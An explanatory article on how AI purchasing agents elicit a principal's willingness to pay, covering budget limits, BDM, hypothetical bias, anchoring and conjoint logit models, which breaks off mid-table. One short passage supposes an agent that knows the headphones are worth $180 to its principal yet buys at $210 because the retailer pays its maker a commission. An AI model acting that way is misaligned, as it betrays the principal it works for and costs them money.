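# How AI purchasing agents learn what their principals are willing to pay

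## What a purchasing agent needs to know about its principal

A purchasing agent is an AI system that searches for, chooses, bargains over or pays for goods on behalf of a principal, who may be a person or an organisation. Most such agents run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, so a principal can instruct them in ordinary sentences. An agent can look up an item's price in seconds, but not what the item is worth to its principal, which features the principal would pay extra for, or how much the principal is willing to spend. Economists and market researchers call any procedure for finding out such things elicitation, and they worked on it for decades before AI purchasing agents existed.

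By late 2026 several agents can handle a purchase from search to payment. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count of orders at merchants in its network, names Meta's Muse, ChatGPT and Grok among them, and puts agent orders in the week of Black Friday at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. That growth started from almost nothing, and Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, put the agents' share at about one order in 6,150. Most people still complete their purchases themselves. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54 percent of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 percent trusted it to handle transactions for them. ChatGPT Wallet, a payment tool that opened to some US subscribers in November, suits this caution, since OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes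 a security check for every purchase. OpenAI expects users to hand over whole purchases later, within spending limits, product categories or time periods that they set in advance, according to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. Some sellers are trying to keep agents out. Amazon moved to block Muse almost immediately, and United Airlines announced restrictions in November.

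A person who approves each order can catch an agent's worst misjudgements. Once they stop approving orders, the purchases depend on what the agent knows about them.

### Willingness to pay and the budget limit

Suppose a traveller wants headphones for a long flight. One particular pair is worth $180 to them, and they tell their agent it can spend up to $250.

The $180 is the traveller's willingness to pay, the highest price at which they would still rather have the headphones than keep the money. The $250 is the budget limit, the most the principal can or will let the agent spend. The traveller may have set it higher to leave room for tax and delivery, or because a better pair would be worth more to them. A budget limit can also be lower than willingness to pay, as when a student values the same headphones at $180 but has only $120 in the bank.

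Economists measure a buyer's gain from a purchase as surplus, which is willingness to pay minus the price paid. If the agent buys the headphones for $150, the traveller gains $30. The agent only has an estimate of the principal's willingness to pay, so a sensible agent buys when the price is no higher than that estimate and is within the budget limit.

Suppose the agent thinks the headphones are worth $220 to the traveller and buys them at $210. They are worth only $180 to the traveller, who loses $30. Spending caps and payment mandates, which enforce what a principal has authorised, would let this purchase through because it is $40 under the limit. If the agent instead thinks the headphones are worth $130, it passes on them at $150, and the traveller forgoes $30 of surplus.

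The two mistakes are equally bad here, but the traveller is much more likely to notice the overpayment. A charge of $210 appears on a card statement, and the traveller can complain, return the headphones or correct the agent. The statement doesn't show the offers the agent turned down. An agent that learns only from its principal's complaints would tend to become more cautious, and the principal might mistake its low spending for good judgement.

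A larger error in the agent's estimate does more damage. Suppose the agent receives a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, at a price equally likely to fall anywhere between $100 and $300. An agent that knew the traveller would pay up to $180 would gain the traveller $16 on average, because it would buy 40 percent of the time at an average surplus of $40. An agent with a wrong estimate makes the wrong decision only when the price falls between its estimate and $180.

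| Agent's estimate | Prices at which it errs | Chance of such a price | Average loss when it errs | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $130 | $130 to $180 | 25% | $25 | $6.25 |
| $180 | none | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| $220 | $180 to $220 | 20% | $20 | $4.00 |
| $250 | $180 to $250 | 35% | $35 | $12.25 |

If *v* is the true willingness to pay and *e* is the estimate, the expected loss is (*e* − *v*)² / 400. Doubling the error quadruples the loss, because a larger error makes a wrong decision both more likely and more costly. Small errors cost almost nothing, which matters because no elicitation method gets a person's valuation right to the dollar.

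The bottom row describes an agent that treats the budget limit as the traveller's willingness to pay. That is an easy mistake when $250 is the only number in the instructions, and it loses about three quarters of the $16 that a well-informed agent would have gained. The limit still helps, because an agent with no limit that bought at every price up to $300 would leave the traveller $20 worse off on average. But a limit only caps the loss from a bad estimate, and a higher limit allows a larger loss.

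### The expected price

Principals often also have in mind a price they expect or hope to pay. The traveller may have seen the headphones at $160 last month and expect to pay about that. This is a belief about the market, and it can be wrong even when the traveller's valuation is right. If the price has gone up to $170, the headphones are still worth buying. An agent that took "around $160" as a ceiling would pass them up and forgo a $10 gain.

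An expected price is a more useful target than willingness to pay. When an agent bargains, as agents did for people in the Project Deal trial, willingness to pay sets the price above which it should walk away, but gives little guidance on how good a deal to hold out for. A seller who would accept $140 may open at $175. If the traveller is willing to pay $180, an agent that agrees to $175 at once gets $5 of surplus when $40 was available. Prices elsewhere also matter. If another shop sells the identical pair for $150, the agent should not pay $175, however much the traveller wants the pair.

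A price in a request can mean at least three things. "Headphones, about $200" might be the buyer's limit, what the headphones are worth to the buyer, or a guess at the going rate, and the right behaviour at $210 is different for each. A buyer who meant a hard limit doesn't want the agent to buy at that price. A buyer who was guessing at the going rate may be glad to pay $210, or may think even $190 is too much, and the agent can't tell which from the request.

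Willingness to pay also depends on the situation. People tend to accept a higher price for a soft drink in a luxury hotel than for the same drink at a beach bar. The traveller's $180 applies to a particular week that includes a long flight, and an agent that reused the number six months later could be far from the right figure.

### Trade-offs between features

So far the agent has considered one product. Real shops stock dozens of headphones, and the traveller cannot value each one in advance. The agent needs a way to work out those values, so it has to know how much each feature is worth to the traveller.

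Suppose a basic pair of headphones is worth $110 to the traveller, noise cancelling adds $50, and a 30-hour battery instead of a 20-hour one adds $20. A noise-cancelling pair is then worth $180 with the 30-hour battery and $160 with the 20-hour one. The agent finds the 30-hour pair for $170 and the 20-hour pair for $140. The 20-hour pair is the better buy because it gives the traveller a surplus of $20 rather than $10.

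An agent that estimated the longer battery to be worth $40 would value the plainer pair at only $140, find no surplus in it, and buy the other pair, leaving its principal $10 worse off. This agent had the right budget limit and the right value for the pair it bought, $180, and it paid less than either. The traveller would probably be content with the purchase too, so errors in trade-offs are even harder to spot than overpayment.

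Adding up features like this is a simplification. Long battery life may be worth a lot on a twelve-hour flight and nothing on a commute. No discount can make up for missing some requirements, such as the headphones arriving before the traveller leaves.

### How an agent fails to learn preferences

*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on the economics of AI agents, gives two reasons why an agent may fail to recover its principal's full preferences. The first, which the chapter calls an articulation limit, is that the principal cannot fully or consistently state what they want. Its example is a Netflix viewer, who might in principle be able to rank every title in the catalogue but could not do so in practice. The second, a synthesis limit, is that the agent misreads what the principal did state, either through faulty inference or through hallucination, in which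 a model makes things up.

Both limits appear in the headphones example. If the agent asks what ten more hours of battery are worth, the traveller may have no idea, which is an articulation limit. If the traveller writes "up to $250" and the agent records a valuation of $250, that is a synthesis limit. The two need different remedies. A more capable model should misread less, but articulation limits call for better questions or evidence from behaviour, because the principal never gave an answer to interpret. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a house-hunting assistant that notices its user keeps favouring homes with large windows near parks, and infers a taste for natural light and green space that the user never mentioned.

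Learning a principal's preferences is separate from honouring them. An agent might know that the headphones are worth $180 to its principal and still buy them at $210 because the retailer pays the agent's maker a commission. Better elicitation would not prevent this. Economists have written extensively about this kind of disloyalty, usually taking the principal's preferences as known and studying how to design the agent's incentives.

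The division between articulation and synthesis is not clean, because it assumes that the principal already has a preference to state. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published response to the chapter, argues that when an agent fails to infer what its principal wants, the failure often reflects the principal's own imprecise, latent or changing understanding of it. On this view, it is fair to compare an agent with what the person would have managed alone, but not with an all-knowing shopper, and an agent may be most useful when it helps the person find out what they want.

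Rothschild is surely right about some purchases, but a benchmark that Visa (2026) released in November suggests that agents also fail when the needs are definite. Visa put 22 AI models through 15 shopping tasks, three times each. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) explains that the shopper was also an AI system. It worked from a fixed list of needs, such as a television that suits a child's games console and comes with a 30-day return window. It volunteered some of these needs but revealed others, including its budget, only when the model drew them out in conversation. To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement and then make the right decision, which was sometimes to buy nothing.

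The models passed 57.2 percent of runs overall, with the best at 82.2 percent and the worst at 28.9 percent. The five that uncovered the most hidden needs averaged 70.2 percent, compared with 44.4 percent for the five that uncovered the fewest. Some of that gap comes from the scoring rules, which fail a model that asks too little even if it picks a suitable television. Models also often failed a task they had already passed, and they passed all three attempts at the same task in only 34.2 percent of cases. The shopper's needs were the same in each attempt, so vague or shifting wants cannot explain the different results.

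In 54 percent of the failed runs, or roughly 23 percent of all runs, the model still made a purchase. Some of those purchases may have suited the shopper, because the count includes cases where the model bought without uncovering everything. Even so, a model that has not found out what its principal needs will often buy anyway. Visa's scores count passes and failures, so they don't measure how much a wrong purchase would have cost.

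### Why some purchases are harder to delegate

Shahidi and colleagues expect the difficulty of learning a principal's preferences to depend heavily on how many things the principal cares about. They compare selling a house with buying one. A seller wants a high price and a quick sale, so the agent only has to learn how much money the seller would give up to sell sooner. A buyer may care about location, commute, schools, safety, layout, style, age and resale value. Most people find it easier to choose a buyer than a house, and the same is true of anyone choosing for them. Shahidi and colleagues also note that when preferences have many dimensions, small errors in reporting them can propagate.

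If an agent is valuing headphones with ten features, and its estimate of what each feature is worth to its principal is typically off by $10, its valuation of the headphones will typically be off by about $32, provided the errors are independent. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, the expected loss is ten times what it would be if only one feature were uncertain. Errors in the same direction are worse, because an agent that overestimates its principal's wealth may overvalue every feature by $10, and so the headphones by $100.

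Shahidi and colleagues therefore predict that the number of dimensions will be a key predictor of where people adopt agents. This is in slight tension with another of their predictions, that agents will first gain ground in markets where people already hire human help, such as home buying. The two are easier to reconcile if we distinguish assisting from transacting, as Rothschild does. A mistake about the buyer's taste for large windows does little harm when an agent only draws up a shortlist of houses, because the buyer will review it, but the same mistake does much more harm when the agent signs the contract.

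An agent also has to judge when to act alone and when to consult its principal, a skill that Shahidi and colleagues call meta-rationality. To do this, it needs to know roughly how far off its estimate might be. If it knows only that the headphones are worth between $150 and $210 to the traveller, it can safely buy at $120 or pass at $240, but at $175 it should probably ask.

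## Asking the principal to name a price

The obvious way to find out what the headphones are worth to the traveller is to ask. Market researchers have asked shoppers this question for decades, usually to help a company decide what to charge, and have developed several versions of it. An agent can use any of them, but some are less useful to it than they look, because it needs to learn about one person rather than a whole market.

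### Open questions, price ladders and van Westendorp's four questions

The simplest way to ask is with an open question: "What is the most you would pay for these headphones?" Companies rely on it because it is quick and cheap, but pricing experts tend to dislike it. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) quotes a textbook that calls the results of direct questioning "at best useless". Critics usually complain that the question makes people think about price more than they would in a shop, and that it is hard to come up with a figure from nothing.

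The economists André Gabor and Clive Granger developed an easier format in the 1960s. In the Gabor–Granger method, the researcher picks about five prices, say $110, $140, $170, $200 and $230, and shows the shopper one of them at random. The shopper rates how likely they are to buy at that price on a five-point scale. If they answer "definitely" or "probably", the researcher tries a higher price. Otherwise, the researcher tries a lower one. This continues until the researcher finds the highest price the shopper accepts. The traveller, who would pay up to $180, accepts $170 and refuses $200. The researcher records $170, but the answers are consistent with any maximum from $170 to just under $200. Smaller steps would narrow the range but require more questions.

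In 1976, the Dutch economist Peter van Westendorp introduced a different approach, the Price Sensitivity Meter, which consists of four questions. At what price would the headphones be so expensive that you wouldn't consider them? At what price would they be so cheap that you would doubt their quality? At what price do they start to get expensive, but you would still consider them? At what price are they a bargain? Researchers plot a whole sample's answers as four cumulative curves and look at where the curves cross. At one crossing, as many people find the product too cheap as find it too expensive.

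One principal's answers don't make a curve, so an agent can only use the four prices themselves. The "too expensive" price is the closest to willingness to pay, while the price at which headphones start to get expensive probably reflects more of what the traveller expects to pay. The "too cheap" price may be the most useful addition, because an agent looking for the lowest price will find many very cheap listings, and this answer gives the price below which the traveller would want it to be suspicious.

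With all these methods, nothing happens to a shopper who answers carelessly.

### The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure

In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure, now known as BDM, that ties the answer to a real purchase. The traveller states a bid for the headphones. The experimenter then draws a price at random, say between $100 and $300. If the price is no higher than the bid, the traveller must buy the headphones at that price, which is usually less than the bid. Otherwise there is no sale.

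The traveller does best by bidding exactly $180, which is what the headphones are worth to them. If they bid $220 instead, the outcome changes only when the price falls between $180 and $220, and then they pay more than the headphones are worth to them. At lower prices they would have bought the headphones for the same amount anyway, and at higher prices they still buy nothing. If they bid $140, the outcome changes only when the price falls between $140 and $180, and then they miss a purchase that would have left them better off.

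More generally, if the headphones are worth *v* and the price is *p*, the traveller gains *v* − *p* by buying and nothing otherwise. They want to buy whenever *p* is below *v*, and bidding *v* ensures that they buy in exactly those cases. This holds for every possible price, so the traveller doesn't need to know how likely each one is. Economists call such a procedure incentive-compatible, meaning that a person does best by stating their true value.

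However, the traveller has little incentive to bid precisely, because a small error in a bid costs as little as a small error in an agent's estimate. If every price between $100 and $300 is equally likely, a bid $10 too high or too low costs the traveller only 25 cents on average.

The price doesn't have to be random, as long as the bid has no effect on it. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, participants bid for weekly subscriptions to four AI assistants. The researchers picked one assistant at random and offered it at cost to anyone who had bid at least that much. They explained that bidding too low could mean missing a subscription the participant would have valued and bidding too high could mean overpaying, then checked that participants could work through some examples.

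It matters that the bidder doesn't know the price in advance. Goethe tried a version of this procedure in 1797, when he asked a publisher to bid for a new poem and left a sealed minimum price with his lawyer. A bid above the minimum would win the poem at the minimum price, and a lower bid would win nothing. But the lawyer told the publisher the minimum. Any bid above it would then win the poem at the same price, so Goethe never learned what the poem was worth to the publisher.

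### When a principal should understate a limit

A principal who gives an agent a limit is in much the same position as a BDM bidder. Suppose the agent finds the lowest price and buys if it is within the limit. The shops have already posted their prices, so the traveller's limit affects only whether the agent buys, not how much it pays, and the traveller should state the full $180. The agent in *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of when shopping agents may buy without asking, receives a product's price and a note on how it compares with the user's limit.

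If a higher limit raises the price paid, the traveller has a reason to state a lower limit. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) points out that a seller with an estimate of a shopper's willingness to pay can post a personalised price. Some agents also bargain less hard when they have a larger budget. Even when prices are fixed, a higher limit can raise the price paid if the agent takes the first acceptable offer. If the first shop charges $175 and the second charges $150, an agent with a limit of $180 buys at the first, while one with a limit of $160 goes on to the second and saves $25.

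How far to understate the limit depends on how much it affects the price. Suppose a seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anywhere between $100 and $300, and there is a deal if the traveller's limit is at least that high. The final price then lies between the seller's minimum and the limit. The traveller pays the minimum if the seller gets none of the gap between them, as with a posted price, and the full limit if the seller gets all of it.

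| Share of the gap that goes to the seller | Average surplus with a limit of $180 | Best limit to state | Average surplus with that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16.00 | $180 | $16.00 |
| A tenth | $14.40 | $173 | $14.55 |
| Half | $8.00 | $153 | $10.67 |
| All | $0 | $140 | $8.00 |

If *k* is the seller's share, the best limit to state is (180 + 100*k*) / (1 + *k*). If the limit affects the price at all, the traveller benefits from understating it somewhat, but the benefit is small when the effect is small. In the second row, a traveller who lowers the limit to $173 gains 15 cents. In the bottom row, understating is worth $8, even though the traveller gives up every deal with a seller whose minimum is between $140 and $180.

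It is usually better to give the agent two numbers: the true $180 for deciding whether to buy, and a lower target for bargaining. The agent can then still accept $170 from a seller who won't go lower. This works only if the agent keeps the $180 from the seller and bargains properly despite knowing it. Principals who doubt either, or whose agent belongs to a retailer, have a good reason to understate what they would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt mention a similar worry about surveys, that shoppers may answer strategically if they suspect their answers will affect future prices.

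### How much people overstate

Even a principal who wants to be honest may get the number wrong. People tend to name higher prices when they don't have to pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 77 studies from 47 papers that measured willingness to pay for the same product both hypothetically and with real money, through methods such as BDM or an auction. The hypothetical figure was 21 percent higher on average across 115 comparisons, though it was lower in 16 of them.

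Direct questions did better than their reputation suggests. Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts that such questions overstate real willingness to pay by 9 percent for convenience goods, which people buy with little thought, and by 28 percent for specialty goods, which take an unusual amount of searching. The overstatement for shopping goods, where people compare a few options, was not significantly different from that for convenience goods. Estimates from choices between products, which many experts prefer, overstated willingness to pay by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did.

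Suppose the traveller states $180 in a survey, and prices are equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $300. If headphones are a shopping good, the 9 percent figure implies a true value of about $165. An agent that buys at any price up to $180 would lose about 5 percent of the surplus that a well-informed agent would get. If the 28 percent figure applies instead, the true value is about $141. The agent would still buy at any price from $100 to $180, paying $140 on average, so the traveller would gain almost nothing from using it.

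An agent that divided every stated price by 1.09 would be about right on average across many principals, but could still be far off for any one of them. The real-money figures are also imperfect. In studies where participants first practised on mock auctions, the predicted overstatement for direct questions rises from 9 to 33 percent. Practice may make real bids more accurate, in which case the usual figures understate the bias. But only 12 of the comparisons involved such training, and those studies may have differed in other ways.

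It is also unclear how far hypothetical bias applies to what people tell purchasing agents. Someone who fills in a preferences form when setting up an agent is answering a hypothetical question. Someone who gives the agent a card and tells it to buy headphones today for up to $180 probably overstates less, because the agent can spend that money.

### Whether people understand BDM

Real money only helps if people understand how their answer affects what they pay. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tested this using a card with a known value of $2. Participants stated the lowest price they would accept for the card, and sold it at a random price if that price met their minimum. This is BDM with participants selling instead of buying, and the right answer is $2. Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, reports that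 only 16.7 percent gave that answer.

Cason and Plott's explanation is that many participants thought they would receive the price they named. A seller who believes this asks for more than the card is worth. Similarly, a buyer who expected to pay the price they named would bid less than the item is worth. So a principal who thinks the agent will spend the whole limit may set it too low, an error in the opposite direction from hypothetical bias.

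Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the result, with only 7.9 percent of participants giving the right answer. They also ran closely related tasks, but the misconception that fitted the BDM answers could not explain what participants did in them. People clearly make mistakes in BDM, but it is less clear that they all share this misconception.

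Späth asked whether the answers are still good for comparing items. In the experiment, 75 participants received an object worth 60 units of experimental money and another 75 received one worth 30. Only 13 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second stated a price that maximised their earnings. However, the average asking price was 73 for the more valuable object and 54 for the other, so the answers reflected the difference in value but understated it, at 19 units instead of 30.

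The stakes in Späth's experiment were very low. Each unit was worth one euro cent, and prices ran from 0 to 100, so a participant who asked for 73 when the object was worth 60 lost less than a cent on average. Asking for 54 when it was worth 30 cost about three cents. Many participants may not have thought the right answer worth working out, and those who spent longer on the instructions got it right more often. The instructions were also minimal and gave no examples. *Testing Willingness to Pay Elicitation Mechanisms in the Field* (Burchardi, de Quidt and colleagues, 2021) reports much better results from rural Uganda, where comprehension was very high and 86 percent of participants bid optimally for a voucher of known value.

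Another remedy is to change the format. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) compares sealed-bid auctions, in which people have to think through prices they can't see, with auctions in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. In a rising auction, it is obvious that you should stay in while the price is below your value and drop out once it is above. If everyone does this, the auction ends at the second-highest value. Kagel, Harstad and Levin ran rising auctions in 1987 in which each bidder knew what the prize was worth to them, and 76 percent ended at the second-highest value. An agent can offer its principal a similarly simple decision by finding a real price first and then asking whether to buy.

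### Anchoring

Participants in those experiments knew what the item was worth. With real products, people may have no exact figure in mind, and an irrelevant number can then affect their answer. Psychologists call this anchoring.

In the best-known demonstration with consumer goods, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70 (*Coherent Arbitrariness*, 2003). For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. One of the two answers could lead to a real purchase, and if it was the second, BDM set the price.

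The digits should have had no effect, but students with above-median numbers stated prices 57 to 107 percent higher than the rest. The fifth of students with the lowest numbers would pay $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the highest would pay $56. Even so, more than 95 percent of students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices, pick a price within it more or less arbitrarily, and then keep later answers consistent with that price.

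This is a particular problem for an agent trying to learn how much more the traveller would pay for a better product. Students with the lowest numbers valued the keyboard at about $7 more than the trackball, and those with the highest at about $29 more. The ratio of the two prices was much steadier, at roughly two to one in both groups. Stated prices seem to be better evidence of the ratio between two products' values than of the dollar difference.

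Anchoring may not usually be this strong. Each fifth of the class had only about 11 people, and the students hadn't seen the market prices. Cason and Plott's results also suggest that some odd answers reflect confusion about BDM rather than unstable preferences. But Ariely and colleagues found anchoring again in a second experiment, in which 132 participants named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise. They had already heard the noise, so they knew what they were pricing. On average, they asked for 60 cents after considering an offer of 50 cents, compared with 40 cents after an offer of 10 cents.

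The range of possible prices can have a similar effect, although in theory the maximum should make no difference. *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2026) reports an experiment in which people stated a selling price for an item worth $3. When the random price could go up to $6, they asked for $3.41 on average. They asked for about 74 cents less when the maximum was $4, and for $5.45 on average when it was above $6.

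Mamadehussene and Sguera (2023), in *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism*, explain more charitably why the range might matter. Working out what something is worth to you takes effort, and the possible prices affect whether that effort is worthwhile. If the headphones will cost between $20 and $60, a traveller who would clearly pay more than $60 has no reason to find out whether their limit is $150 or $180. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) also finds that BDM can fall short when it takes effort for people to learn their own values. This effort may well be part of why the range matters for real products, but it can't explain Horlick and colleagues' result, because their participants already knew the item was worth $3.

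### What an agent can do with a stated price

An agent that needs a price from its principal should ask for one before mentioning any prices itself. A slider that runs to $500, or a suggested budget based on what other people spend, could easily change the answer. The agent should also ask separately what the item is worth to the principal and how much the agent may spend.

The stated price is accurate enough for the agent to reject many offers and accept others without asking again. As a reasonable rule of thumb, prices stated in advance are 10 to 30 percent too high on average, and the error is larger for unfamiliar or specialised products. If the traveller states $180, the agent could buy without asking below about $140, decline above $180, and check with the traveller in between. If prices were equally likely to fall anywhere from $100 to $300, it would have to check one time in five.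 It could use a narrower range for something the traveller buys every month.

This margin covers the average bias, but one person's error could be larger or in the other direction. For an expensive purchase, the agent may also want to ask about an offer at $190, in case the traveller stated a low limit to get a better deal. The agent should still never buy above the limit without permission. A price within the limit isn't sufficient reason to buy, either. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, a second model checks whether the product information shows that the item resolves the shopper's main concern. If the information doesn't show this, the agent can at most ask the shopper to confirm.

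When the agent does check, it should ask about the actual offer: "These are $165 including delivery. Shall I buy them?" The question is easy to understand, and as long as the answer doesn't affect later prices, the traveller has no reason to misstate their preference. A yes shows only that the headphones are worth at least $165 to the traveller, who might have paid $170 or $300. That is enough for this purchase, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about what the traveller would pay in the next one.

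## Working out trade-offs from choices

Even if the agent knows that the traveller would pay $165 for one pair of headphones, it can't tell which of two other pairs they would prefer. The traveller may not be able to put a price on each feature, but can probably look at two pairs with prices and say which they would buy. Conjoint analysis estimates the value of each feature from a series of such choices.

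Conjoint analysis began in mathematical psychology, and market researchers later adopted it. At first they asked people to rate whole products on a scale. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), which describes a platform for running conjoint studies with generative AI, explains that choices have since become the standard format because choosing is closer to what people do in a shop and because economists already had a statistical model of it.

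### Designing the questions

The researcher first decides which features to vary and which versions of each to show. Suppose the headphones come with or without noise cancelling, with a 20-hour or 30-hour battery, from one of three brands and at one of five prices. That makes 60 possible products and 1,770 possible pairs, so the researcher has to pick a small set of questions, often 12 to 18.

A useful question makes the traveller give something up. They might choose between noise-cancelling headphones with a 20-hour battery at $170 and a plain pair with a 30-hour battery at $130. If one pair were better in every respect and cheaper, nearly everyone would choose it, so the researcher would learn nothing.

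The researcher also varies the price independently of the features. In shops, noise-cancelling headphones nearly always cost more, and they often come from a better brand and have better sound, so it is hard to tell which of these a buyer paid for. In a survey, the same pair can cost $130 in one question and $190 in another.

Many surveys also let people choose to buy nothing. An agent needs some answers of this kind, because a choice between two pairs shows only which one the traveller prefers, not whether either is worth its price.

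### The logit model

People don't choose with perfect consistency. The traveller might pick the noise-cancelling pair today and the plain pair tomorrow, at the same prices. Random utility theory, which goes back to Louis Thurstone's work on food preferences in the 1920s, allows for this by splitting the appeal of each option into two parts:

*U* = *V* + *ε*

Here *V* is the part that depends on the features and price in the model, and *ε* is everything else, such as the colour, the traveller's mood or a lapse of attention. The traveller picks the option with the highest *U*. If *ε* follows a particular bell-like distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and is independent across options, the probability of choosing A over B is

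P(A) = exp(*V*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(*V*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*V*<sub>B</sub>))

This is the logit model. Suppose that for our traveller

*V* = 2.2 + 1.2 × (noise cancelling) + 0.4 × (30-hour battery) − 0.02 × (price in dollars)

where each feature counts as 1 if the headphones have it and 0 if they don't. Buying nothing has a *V* of zero. Now suppose the traveller chooses between two pairs that differ only in noise cancelling and price.

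| Extra cost of the noise-cancelling pair | Difference in *V* | Chance the traveller picks it |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.8 | 69% |
| $40 | 0.4 | 60% |
| $60 | 0 | 50% |
| $100 | −0.8 | 31% |

The researcher sees the choices and has to work out the coefficients from them. For any set of coefficients, the formula gives the probability of each answer the traveller gave, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole series. A computer searches for the coefficients that make this probability as high as possible, which is called maximum likelihood estimation.

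The researcher converts a feature's coefficient to dollars by dividing it by the size of the price coefficient. *logitr* (2022), a paper on software for fitting these models, describes this as common practice. Noise cancelling is worth 1.2 / 0.02 = $60, so the traveller is equally likely to pick a pair with it or an otherwise identical pair that costs $60 less. The longer battery is worth $20, and a basic pair is worth 2.2 / 0.02 = $110. The full-featured pair is therefore worth $190, and at that price the traveller is equally likely to buy it or buy nothing.

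The traveller's true values were $50 for noise cancelling and $180 for the full-featured pair, so this estimate is $10 too high. An error that small costs the traveller very little on average.

### Why the noise cancels out

A coefficient of 1.2 means little on its own, because its size depends on how consistently the traveller answers. Hess and Train (2017) explain that people whose choices depend heavily on factors outside the model have smaller coefficients for everything in it. If the traveller had been distracted by television while answering, the researcher might have found 0.6 for noise cancelling and −0.01 for price. With those coefficients, the traveller would pick the noise-cancelling pair 60 percent of the time when it costs $20 more, rather than 69 percent, but would still be willing to pay $60 for noise cancelling (0.6 / 0.01).

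To see why, suppose the random part is *σ* times as large, so that *U* = *V* + *σε*. Dividing everything by *σ* changes no choices, because the option with the highest *U* still has the highest *U*/*σ*. The researcher can therefore estimate only each coefficient divided by *σ* from the answers. *σ* cancels when the researcher divides one of these estimates by another.

The noise leaves the ratio unchanged only because it shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion. A change in price sensitivity alone changes the ratio. Suppose a wealthier traveller cares just as much about noise cancelling but half as much about each dollar, with coefficients of 1.2 and −0.01. Noise cancelling is worth $120 to this traveller, and the longer battery $40. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, works through the same case with train journeys. When income affects only sensitivity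 to cost, it changes the value of every other feature in the same proportion.

The distracted traveller and the wealthy one have the same price coefficient, −0.01, but noise cancelling is worth twice as much to the wealthy one. If a principal often ignores price differences, the agent should therefore check whether they ignore differences in features too. If they do, they are probably just answering carelessly.

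### When the price coefficient is close to zero

Dividing by the price coefficient gives unreliable estimates of willingness to pay when that coefficient is small and uncertain. If the coefficient for noise cancelling is 1.2, a price coefficient of −0.02 gives $60, but −0.005 gives $240 and −0.001 gives $1,200. At zero the estimate is undefined, and just above zero it is large and negative.

In a simulation for *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay*, Carson and Czajkowski (2019) repeatedly drew a feature coefficient and a price coefficient at random, each with an average size of 1 and just enough precision to pass the usual test of statistical significance. For each draw, they divided the feature coefficient by the price coefficient to estimate willingness to pay. The standard deviation of this ratio was 0.82 after 100 draws, 24 after 1,000 and nearly 12,800 after 100 million.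 It does not converge because occasional draws with a price coefficient near zero produce enormous values.

The median was much more stable, at 0.97 in every run of 1,000 draws or more. But the middle 95 percent of values ranged from about −0.5 to 4.3. If our $60 estimate were equally uncertain, its range would be about −$31 to $257, which is too wide to be much help to an agent deciding whether to pay $40 extra.

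Carson and Czajkowski solve this by fitting the model so that a higher price can only make a product less attractive. This rules out the nonsensical negative values and, in small samples, narrows the range considerably. The estimate can still be extremely large when people hardly respond to price. An agent can reduce that risk by asking about bigger price differences. If the two pairs always cost within $5 of each other, the traveller's answers will show very little about how much they care about money.

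### One person and a handful of answers

A company setting a price can survey a thousand people, and many of the individual errors average out. An agent buying for one traveller has only that traveller's answers, and each answer contains little information.

Suppose the agent already knows that the price coefficient is −0.02 and wants to learn only what noise cancelling is worth to the traveller. The most informative question is one that the traveller is equally likely to answer either way. Even if every question were like that, the typical error after *n* answers would be roughly 2 / (0.02 × √*n*), or $100 / √*n*. That is $50 after four answers, $25 after 16 and $10 after 100.

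A real agent has a harder task because it must estimate coefficients for price and several features at once. Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch (2005), in *Hierarchical Bayes Models*, recall that analysts used to estimate 16 values from 16 observations per person, with extremely inaccurate results. A more decisive principal would help, because doubling all the coefficients halves the error for a given number of answers. But the agent has little control over how decisive its principal is, so it needs either information from other people or better questions.

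### Borrowing from other people's answers

Suppose the agent's maker has surveyed many headphone buyers and found that noise cancelling is worth $40 to them on average, with a standard deviation of $25. Before asking anything, the agent should guess $40. If the traveller's answers then point to $60, the agent should choose a figure in between and move closer to $60 as it gets more answers.

Hierarchical Bayes applies this idea to all the features at once. The model has two levels, one for how each person chooses and one for how values vary across the population. *Understanding HB* (Johnson, 2000) describes how a computer fits the model. The computer starts with rough guesses and estimates the population's averages and spread from everyone's current estimates. It then revises each person's estimates to fit both their own answers and the population, and repeats these two steps thousands of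 times. A person's final estimates depend mostly on their own answers if the model fits their choices well, and otherwise stay closer to the population average.

The model can be written in dollars from the start, as 0.02 × (110 + 60 × noise cancelling + 20 × battery − price). Hess shows that for a single set of fixed coefficients this is the same model, with the same fit and valuations. In a varied population, this form is convenient because the researcher can describe directly how dollar values differ between people. The next table does this for noise cancelling, using the population above and the error of $100 / √*n*.

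| Traveller's answers | Typical error from those answers alone | Weight on the traveller's own answers | Combined estimate | Typical error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% | $40 | $25 |
| 4 | $50 | 20% | $44 | $22 |
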